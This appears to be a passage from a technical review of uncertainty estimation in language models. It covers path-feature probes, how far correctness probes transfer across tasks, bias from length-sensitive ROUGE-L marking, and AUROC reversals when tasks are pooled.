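The tests covered nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The five tasks, with 10,000 questions each, came from *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). They are MMLU, CosmosQA, HellaSwag, HaluDial and HaluSum. CosmosQA tests commonsense reading comprehension. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, in HaluDial a reply in a dialogue, and in HaluSum a summary of a news story.

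The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, averaged over the nine models. Lower is better.

| Task | Maximum probability | Path features alone | Path features and probability | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 21.1 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| CosmosQA | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| HellaSwag | 13.0 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| HaluDial | 23.3 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 14.4 |
| HaluSum | 34.2 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 10.8 |

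The full probe beat maximum probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task, and lost the other four by less than 0.3 points each. Path features alone beat it in 35. Six of their ten losses were on CosmosQA, where maximum probability already did well.

The gains were largest where maximum probability did worst, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between the AURC of maximum probability and the improvement. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a low AURC has little room to fall. The largest gain, 21.8 points, was for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, where AURC fell from 50.5 to 28.7. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, so unless this model got more than 50.5% of the questions wrong, maximum probability did no better than a random order. Because the baseline was so weak, the size of this gain exaggerates how good the probe is.

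Most of the other large gains are on HaluSum. HaluSum and HaluDial originally had two options per question, and the benchmark's creators added two more, taken at random from other questions. A summary of a different news story should be easy to reject, so the model often has only two plausible options. The probe might also have learned a pattern in these artificial questions, such as a model's habit of choosing a particular letter when it is wrong. A classifier trained only on the chosen letter and the lengths of the options would be a useful control.

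To compare the path probe with hidden states, Eusebi and colleagues trained a small neural network on the states from every layer. They report that the path probe matched or beat this network in 24 combinations and came within 2 points in another 6. Many of the 24 are near ties, and the path probe had the lower AURC in at most 12. On HaluSum the network did better for all nine models, by 6.6 points on average. The path features therefore leave out a good deal of usable information there, but they have the advantage that a person can inspect them.

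A flexible network with so many inputs can fit chance patterns in its training data, so the network isn't a true upper limit, even though the team calls it a "ceiling". Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input under the same conditions in *From Signals to Transfer* and found that combining the hidden states of all layers did not always work better than using one layer.

### Right and wrong answers at the same confidence

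The tests on confident errors did not show whether internal differences remain when output confidence is equal. To test this, Eusebi and colleagues first sorted answers into bands of maximum probability and measured AUROC within each band. Maximum probability scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 outside the highest band, partly because confidence hardly varies within a band. The probe did better in nearly all bands, which is stronger evidence that the path contains information beyond the probability of the chosen letter.

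They also show two MMLU answers from Qwen2.5-14B, one right and one wrong, each with a maximum probability of about 0.97. They express each feature's value at each layer as a number of standard deviations from the average at that layer.

- In the wrong answer, the path already pointed strongly towards its endpoint in the first 30% of the layers, about 3 standard deviations above average. More of its length came late, and it was unusually straight through much of the second half.
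- The right answer had no such early agreement, and more of its path length came in the first half.

A filter based on maximum probability would treat these answers alike, though their paths differ. But any two answers, even two correct ones, will differ somewhere among 528 values, so this pair can't show that these differences indicate an error. On HaluSum, the coefficients had the opposite pattern, with a correct answer predicted both by efficient paths and by layers just past the middle agreeing with the endpoint. The team nevertheless describes HaluSum errors as premature commitment in the first half of the network followed by a large late correction. This description fits the late updates better than it fits the endpoint coefficients.

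To go beyond one example, the team averaged over 100 matched pairs from Llama 3.2 3B, separately for HaluSum and HaluDial. Each pair consisted of an error that the probe flagged and a correct answer that it accepted. Both came from the most confident 30% of answers, and their maximum probabilities differed by at most 0.02. When two answers have the same p, the terms for b and p cancel, and the difference between their scores before σ is

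$$\sum_j (w_j + v_j\,p)\,(\varphi_j^{\text{wrong}} - \varphi_j^{\text{right}})$$

The maps show the average absolute value of each term in this sum, by feature and layer. Most of the difference came from the second half of the network. The size of the updates mattered most, starting around the middle layers for HaluSum but only near the last layer for HaluDial.

These maps indicate where the probe's evidence comes from, but they do not measure the probe's accuracy, because the team chose pairs that the probe classified correctly and kept those with the largest gaps in estimated error. Taking absolute values also hides whether a feature is higher or lower in wrong answers. If a feature were higher by 1 in half of the wrong answers and lower by 1 in the other half, its average difference would be 0, but the map would show it as a strong signal. Applying the same procedure to pairs of correct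 answers would show how much of the pattern appears without any error.

The layer at which models settle on an answer letter is also evidence against the claim that errors generally come from committing too early. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used a trained linear map to convert the hidden state after each layer into option probabilities. For five models on eleven multiple-choice datasets, the probability of the chosen option rose abruptly at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and test, but below 0.3 in 58 of them.

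Both results can be true. Kim and colleagues mainly compare average probabilities, which can coincide even if individual paths differ. A path of MLP updates can also point towards its endpoint before the option probabilities have separated. Eusebi and colleagues therefore use "commitment" to describe the geometry of the path, which doesn't mean that the model has already chosen its answer.

### Missing baselines and the multiple-choice format

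Eusebi and colleagues do not compare their probe with token entropy or chain-of-embedding. An entropy baseline would probably have changed little, because entropy and probability performed similarly on MMLU with three other models. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) reports AUROCs for entropy and probability, respectively, of 0.742 and 0.712 with Gemma 7B, 0.693 and 0.698 with Llama 2 7B, and 0.791 and 0.781 with Llama 3 8B. Probability can therefore be a reasonable score on MMLU, although it was not in the test of Llama 3.2 3B.

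Leaving out chain-of-embedding matters more because, like the probe, it measures lengths and angles across layers. A fair comparison would train a logistic regression on chain-of-embedding's two features, since CoE-R and CoE-C are fixed formulas that don't learn from labels. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the MLP updates are more informative than the complete hidden states or whether most of the gain comes from training.

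The method also needs one well-defined position for the answer. In free text, an error may lie in any of several tokens, and it is unclear which token's path to use or how to combine the paths. SIVR avoids this choice by using every token.

### Whether a probe works on other tasks

Eusebi and colleagues fit a separate probe for each model and task, so every new combination needs its own labeled answers. The coefficients also differ between tasks. On HaluSum the signal is concentrated in the last quarter of the layers, while on CosmosQA it is weaker, more spread out, and peaks near the middle. When they trained the probe on four tasks and tested it on the fifth, it beat maximum probability in only some cases.

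Correctness probes on raw hidden states have the same difficulty. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven question sets with three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The probes transferred among the sets of factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or arithmetic questions. They also compared the probes' weight vectors, which are the directions that separate right from wrong answers. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and more similar probes tended to work better on each other's questions (correlation 0.59).

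"Orthogonal" overstates this result. Orthogonal vectors have a cosine of 0, and two random directions in Qwen2.5 7B's 3,584-dimensional hidden state typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. A value near 0.5 would therefore indicate a substantial shared component. *Correctness Is a Direction* gives stronger evidence of separate directions. Across three tasks and five models, no cosine exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in magnitude.

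Two probes can have a cosine of 0 and still detect the same thing. If two coordinates of the hidden state are always equal, a probe that uses only the first and one that uses only the second have orthogonal weights but give identical scores. Azizian and colleagues also found that sparse probes for different tasks used mostly different coordinates, but a sparsity penalty can pick almost arbitrarily among correlated coordinates. The direct transfer tests are therefore better evidence.

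Training on more tasks helps, though the probe may still do worse than one trained on the target task. In *The Geometries of Truth*, a probe trained on six tasks did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. The best combination of the six other probes' directions also did worse, as did a more complex mixture of sixteen small networks. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a more favourable result. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on other question sets, and joint training on three sets improved transfer for all five instruction-tuned models tested. With Qwen2 7B, the gains were 31 and 28 points on two of the sets. Both results can hold because a probe trained on several tasks can do much better than one trained on a single unrelated task and still do worse than one trained on the target task.

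Transfer also varies by model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when moved to new datasets, while probes for Gemma and Qwen did worse than that guess on average. Transfer can also be weak but still better than chance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that separate successful from failed states in reasoning traces. The probes scored above chance in 587 of 600 pairs of different tasks, but the average AUROC for transfer between different types of reasoning was only 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 for Qwen2.5 7B.

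Compact features like those of Eusebi and colleagues might transfer better than raw hidden states. Srey and colleagues compared 19 inputs and found that hidden states and attention features were hard to beat on familiar data but lost much of their lead on new tasks, where several features based on probabilities or on spread across layers held up better. More complex classifiers generally made transfer worse, which favours a linear probe. The comparison did not include the MLP-path features, so it is still untested whether they also transfer better.

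When a probe is used on a task absent from its training, a stricter threshold can reduce the share of wrong answers it accepts, but the probe then also rejects many more correct ones. Azizian and colleagues aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on such a task. With the default threshold, their probes accepted 34% of wrong answers and 52% of correct ones on average. A method designed for several tasks set a stricter threshold, which lowered these rates to 9% and 24%.

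## How answer length and marking rules distort comparisons

An AUROC depends on both the uncertainty score and how the tester marks the answers. Many studies mark free text by its word overlap with a reference answer, which tends to mark long answers wrong even when they are correct. A score that rises with length can then seem to detect errors even if it contains no information about them. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures how much this affects several uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and EigenScore.

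### How word overlap penalises length

The usual overlap measure, ROUGE-L, was designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in the answer and the reference. If that series has m words, the answer n words and the reference r words, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+r}$$

In an example from the paper, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". The model gives the right year in a twelve-word sentence, so its score is 2/13, or 0.15. The paper follows earlier work in requiring at least 0.3, so the answer counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, no answer longer than five words can pass. The rule also accepts some wrong answers, such as "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes", which scores 0.5.

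Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each are right. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so a score that ranks short answers above long ones has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the marking rule rejects 40 of the 50 correct long answers and makes no other mistakes. It marks 60 answers right, 50 of them short, and 140 wrong, 90 of them long. The length score's AUROC rises to 0.74. A useful score with a true AUROC of 0.70 and no connection to length drops to 0.64, below the length score, because 40 of the 140 answers marked wrong are correct.

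### The same answers marked twice

*The Illusion of Progress* tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. It marked each answer with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini, which compared the answer's meaning with the reference. Mistral's accuracy on Natural Questions was 7.8% with ROUGE-L and 39.0% with GPT-4o-mini, so ROUGE-L accepted at most a fifth of the answers that GPT-4o-mini marked correct.

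Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Their judgments had an agreement score of 0.72 with GPT-4o-mini's and 0.14 with ROUGE-L's. These figures exaggerate the usual gap between the two methods, because the team chose answers on which the methods disagreed.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three question sets, for prompts without examples, and each score's correlation with answer length.

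| Score | Llama: ROUGE-L | Llama: judge | Llama: length correlation | Mistral: ROUGE-L | Mistral: judge | Mistral: length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.84 | 0.737 | 0.570 | −0.42 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.31 | 0.679 | 0.633 | −0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.44 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.63 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.83 | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.89 |
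| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | – | 0.908 | 0.644 | – |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.780 | 0.680 | – | 0.864 | 0.645 | – |

With ROUGE-L marking, answer length beat every uncertainty score for both models. With the judge, EigenScore fell by 0.08 for Llama and 0.16 for Mistral, and its lead over average length was only about 0.01. Semantic entropy held up best, rising slightly for Llama, falling by 0.07 for Mistral and staying well ahead of length for both.

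Adding five solved examples to the prompt, which encourages short answers, reduced EigenScore's losses to 0.02 and 0.07. With the judge's marks, average answer length then had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. EigenScore had 0.75 and 0.69, and semantic entropy had 0.77 and 0.73.

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584, with Mistral on Natural Questions. That percentage is calculated relative to the lower score, and the drop is 31.5% relative to the original score.

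The perplexity result has a more serious problem. Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity, and ROUGE-L usually marked long answers wrong, so perplexity should have ranked Mistral's answers worse than chance, but its AUROC was 0.852. Of the 108 AUROCs for prompts without examples, 16 lie between 0.50 and 0.54 and none lies below 0.50. This suggests that the team compared the scores with the marks and then reversed any score that fell below chance. If so, the perplexity figures overstate what a user could achieve without marked answers. EigenScore and semantic entropy rise with length for both models, so their results are less likely to depend on such reversals.

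EigenScore's high correlations with answer length do not prove that it measures only length, because a hard question might produce both longer and more varied answers. But when two signals are this closely related, a tester has to show that the more complicated one, EigenScore, adds information that length does not provide.

### When the score and the marks share a bias

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, separate harmless marking errors from harmful ones. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their result simplifies to

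$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a+b-1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With a and b both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. Every score's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough answers the ranking of scores stays the same. But if the marking errors are related to a score, its AUROC can rise or fall by a different amount from the others. This can change the ranking, and a larger test set would not correct it.

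Length can create such a relation because several scores depend on it directly. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer has a probability of 0.12. Other factors, such as rare words, can also create the relation by raising a model's uncertainty and lowering the overlap with the reference.

The team tested eight uncertainty scores with seven marking methods, using four models and four question sets. The scores' ranking depended on the marking method. Answer length did well under methods based on word overlap or text-embedding similarity, but came last when a language model marked the answers. Four people each checked 450 answers, and their judgements agreed best with two model-based methods, AlignScore and a prompted Qwen2.5 72B.

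Length came last here, which seems to conflict with *The Illusion of Progress*, where it remained informative when the judge marked the answers. The difference may come from the prompts. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which probably left less variation in length. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for answers as brief as possible, but the models often ignored this. The paper also counted refusals as errors. Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt contained examples, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information" is longer than a typical short answer.

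If the same model marks the answers and helps to compute an uncertainty score, its mistakes can affect both the marks and the score. The human check used answers from only one model, so a new task needs its own check.

### Length as a real signal

Length can predict errors even when the marking is sound. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) marked answers by exact match after standardising their format, which does not penalise long solutions. Output length still reached an AUROC of 0.965 for one model on one of five benchmarks. Testers should therefore report results both with and without a control for length, since removing all the effects of length would also remove useful information.

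In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) evaluate a score that combines token entropy with hidden-state directions related to doubt. The score beat the established baselines with and without length control.

One way to control for length is to compare right and wrong answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) does this for four models and two question sets, and length alone then has an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.530. Another way is to measure a score's correlation with length after removing the effect of correctness. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), this left almost no correlation on one question set, but a correlation of about −0.17 on TriviaQA for two of three models.

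Uncertainty scores do not always depend on answer length, even when error rates do. On one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained hallucinations, compared with 85% of the longest fifth, but the uncertainty scores did not consistently depend on length.

### The mix of tasks

Pooling several tasks into one AUROC can also distort comparisons, because it compares right answers from one task with wrong answers from another. Suppose an uncertainty method assigns 1 to wrong trivia answers, 2 to right ones, 3 to wrong arithmetic answers and 4 to right ones. It separates right from wrong answers perfectly within each task. But if the tasks are equally common and half the answers in each are right, its pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because right trivia answers rank below wrong arithmetic answers. A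 second method with an AUROC of 0.80 within and between tasks would have a higher pooled AUROC despite being worse on both tasks. If 90% of the questions were arithmetic, the first method's pooled AUROC would rise to 0.91, above the second's.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) looks for such reversals in published LM-Polygraph data, which contain 35 uncertainty scores for 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B to questions from MMLU, CoQA, GSM8K and TriviaQA. The study splits the questions in half and compares all 595 pairs of scores.

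In the first half, 419 pairs (70%) had a better score that depended on the mix of tasks. Some reversals required extreme mixes, but 350 of these pairs could still reverse when every task made up at least 5% of the questions. In the second half, one score did better on all four tasks in 239 pairs, and 66 of these could still reverse.

Replacing each score with its rank within the task, based on the first half of the questions, removed all 66 reversals. This ranking puts the tasks on a common scale but requires knowing which task each question belongs to. The order still depended on the mix of tasks in 347 of the 595 pairs, mostly because different scores were better at different tasks.

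Marking rules also affected these results. The published marks for CoQA counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched one stored string, and a more tolerant rule changed 676 of the 2,000 marks. In the largest reported reversal, token entropy beat a measure of unusual hidden states on each task separately but lost by 0.12 on a mix of MMLU and CoQA. Under two other marking rules, token entropy won on the same mix by 0.22 and 0.31.

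A smaller test compared seven scores on 1,715 answers by Qwen3-1.7B to questions from the same four datasets. In the first half of these questions, the order of 16 of the 21 pairs of scores could reverse by at least 0.01. In one pair, the score that had won on every task lost by 0.04 on a mix of arithmetic and trivia in the second half. Ranking within tasks reduced this loss only to 0.03, which could be due to chance. The MMLU marks are unreliable because the 16-token limit cut off most answers, and the program could not find an option letter in 169 of 255.

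Most of the chain-of-embedding and entropy studies report an average of per-task AUROCs, which avoids comparing answers from different tasks. This average suits a system that ranks answers within one task, but it does not show whether a single threshold would work for all tasks.

### Which checks the studies made

The original chain-of-embedding study marked answers by exact match, so it avoided the problems of an overlap threshold, but it did not use answer length as a baseline. Averaging hidden states over the tokens stops the score from growing automatically with length, but the score and length could still be correlated. The study reported most results by subject area.

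The *Nature* study of semantic entropy used GPT-4 to mark answers and evaluated each question set separately, but it had no length baseline. The evidence for EigenScore is weaker because, according to Santilli and colleagues, its developers marked answers by ROUGE-L and sentence-embedding similarity. Wang and colleagues' later study of effective rank also used ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.5. They defend ROUGE-L as reliable for short answers, but when the reference is one word, this threshold rejects any answer longer than three words. They reported each question set separately but did not test answer length.

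Of the studies of long reasoning, Furuya and Tanimura's included a length baseline, but Vilas and colleagues' did not. Controlling for length would still leave other causes shared by the score and the mark, such as question difficulty or the use of the same samples for both.

A tester should also fix a score's direction and layer before seeing the results. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the best of 32 independent, uninformative scores would have an average AUROC of about 0.58. Choosing the best of 32 layers would inflate the result less, because neighbouring layers are similar, but it would still inflate it. Chain-of-embedding uses all the layers, so no layer has to be chosen. Wang and colleagues chose the middle layer for their main effective-rank results based on earlier research, and reported other layers separately.

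Higher semantic entropy is expected to indicate a wrong answer, but chain-of-embedding scores have no obvious direction, and the method's developers used marked answers to choose one. Cochran preregistered the expected direction for entropy trajectories. Althoubi fixed the direction of all twelve signals in advance and found that one reversed. With the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a higher answer log-probability predicted correct answers when reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on.
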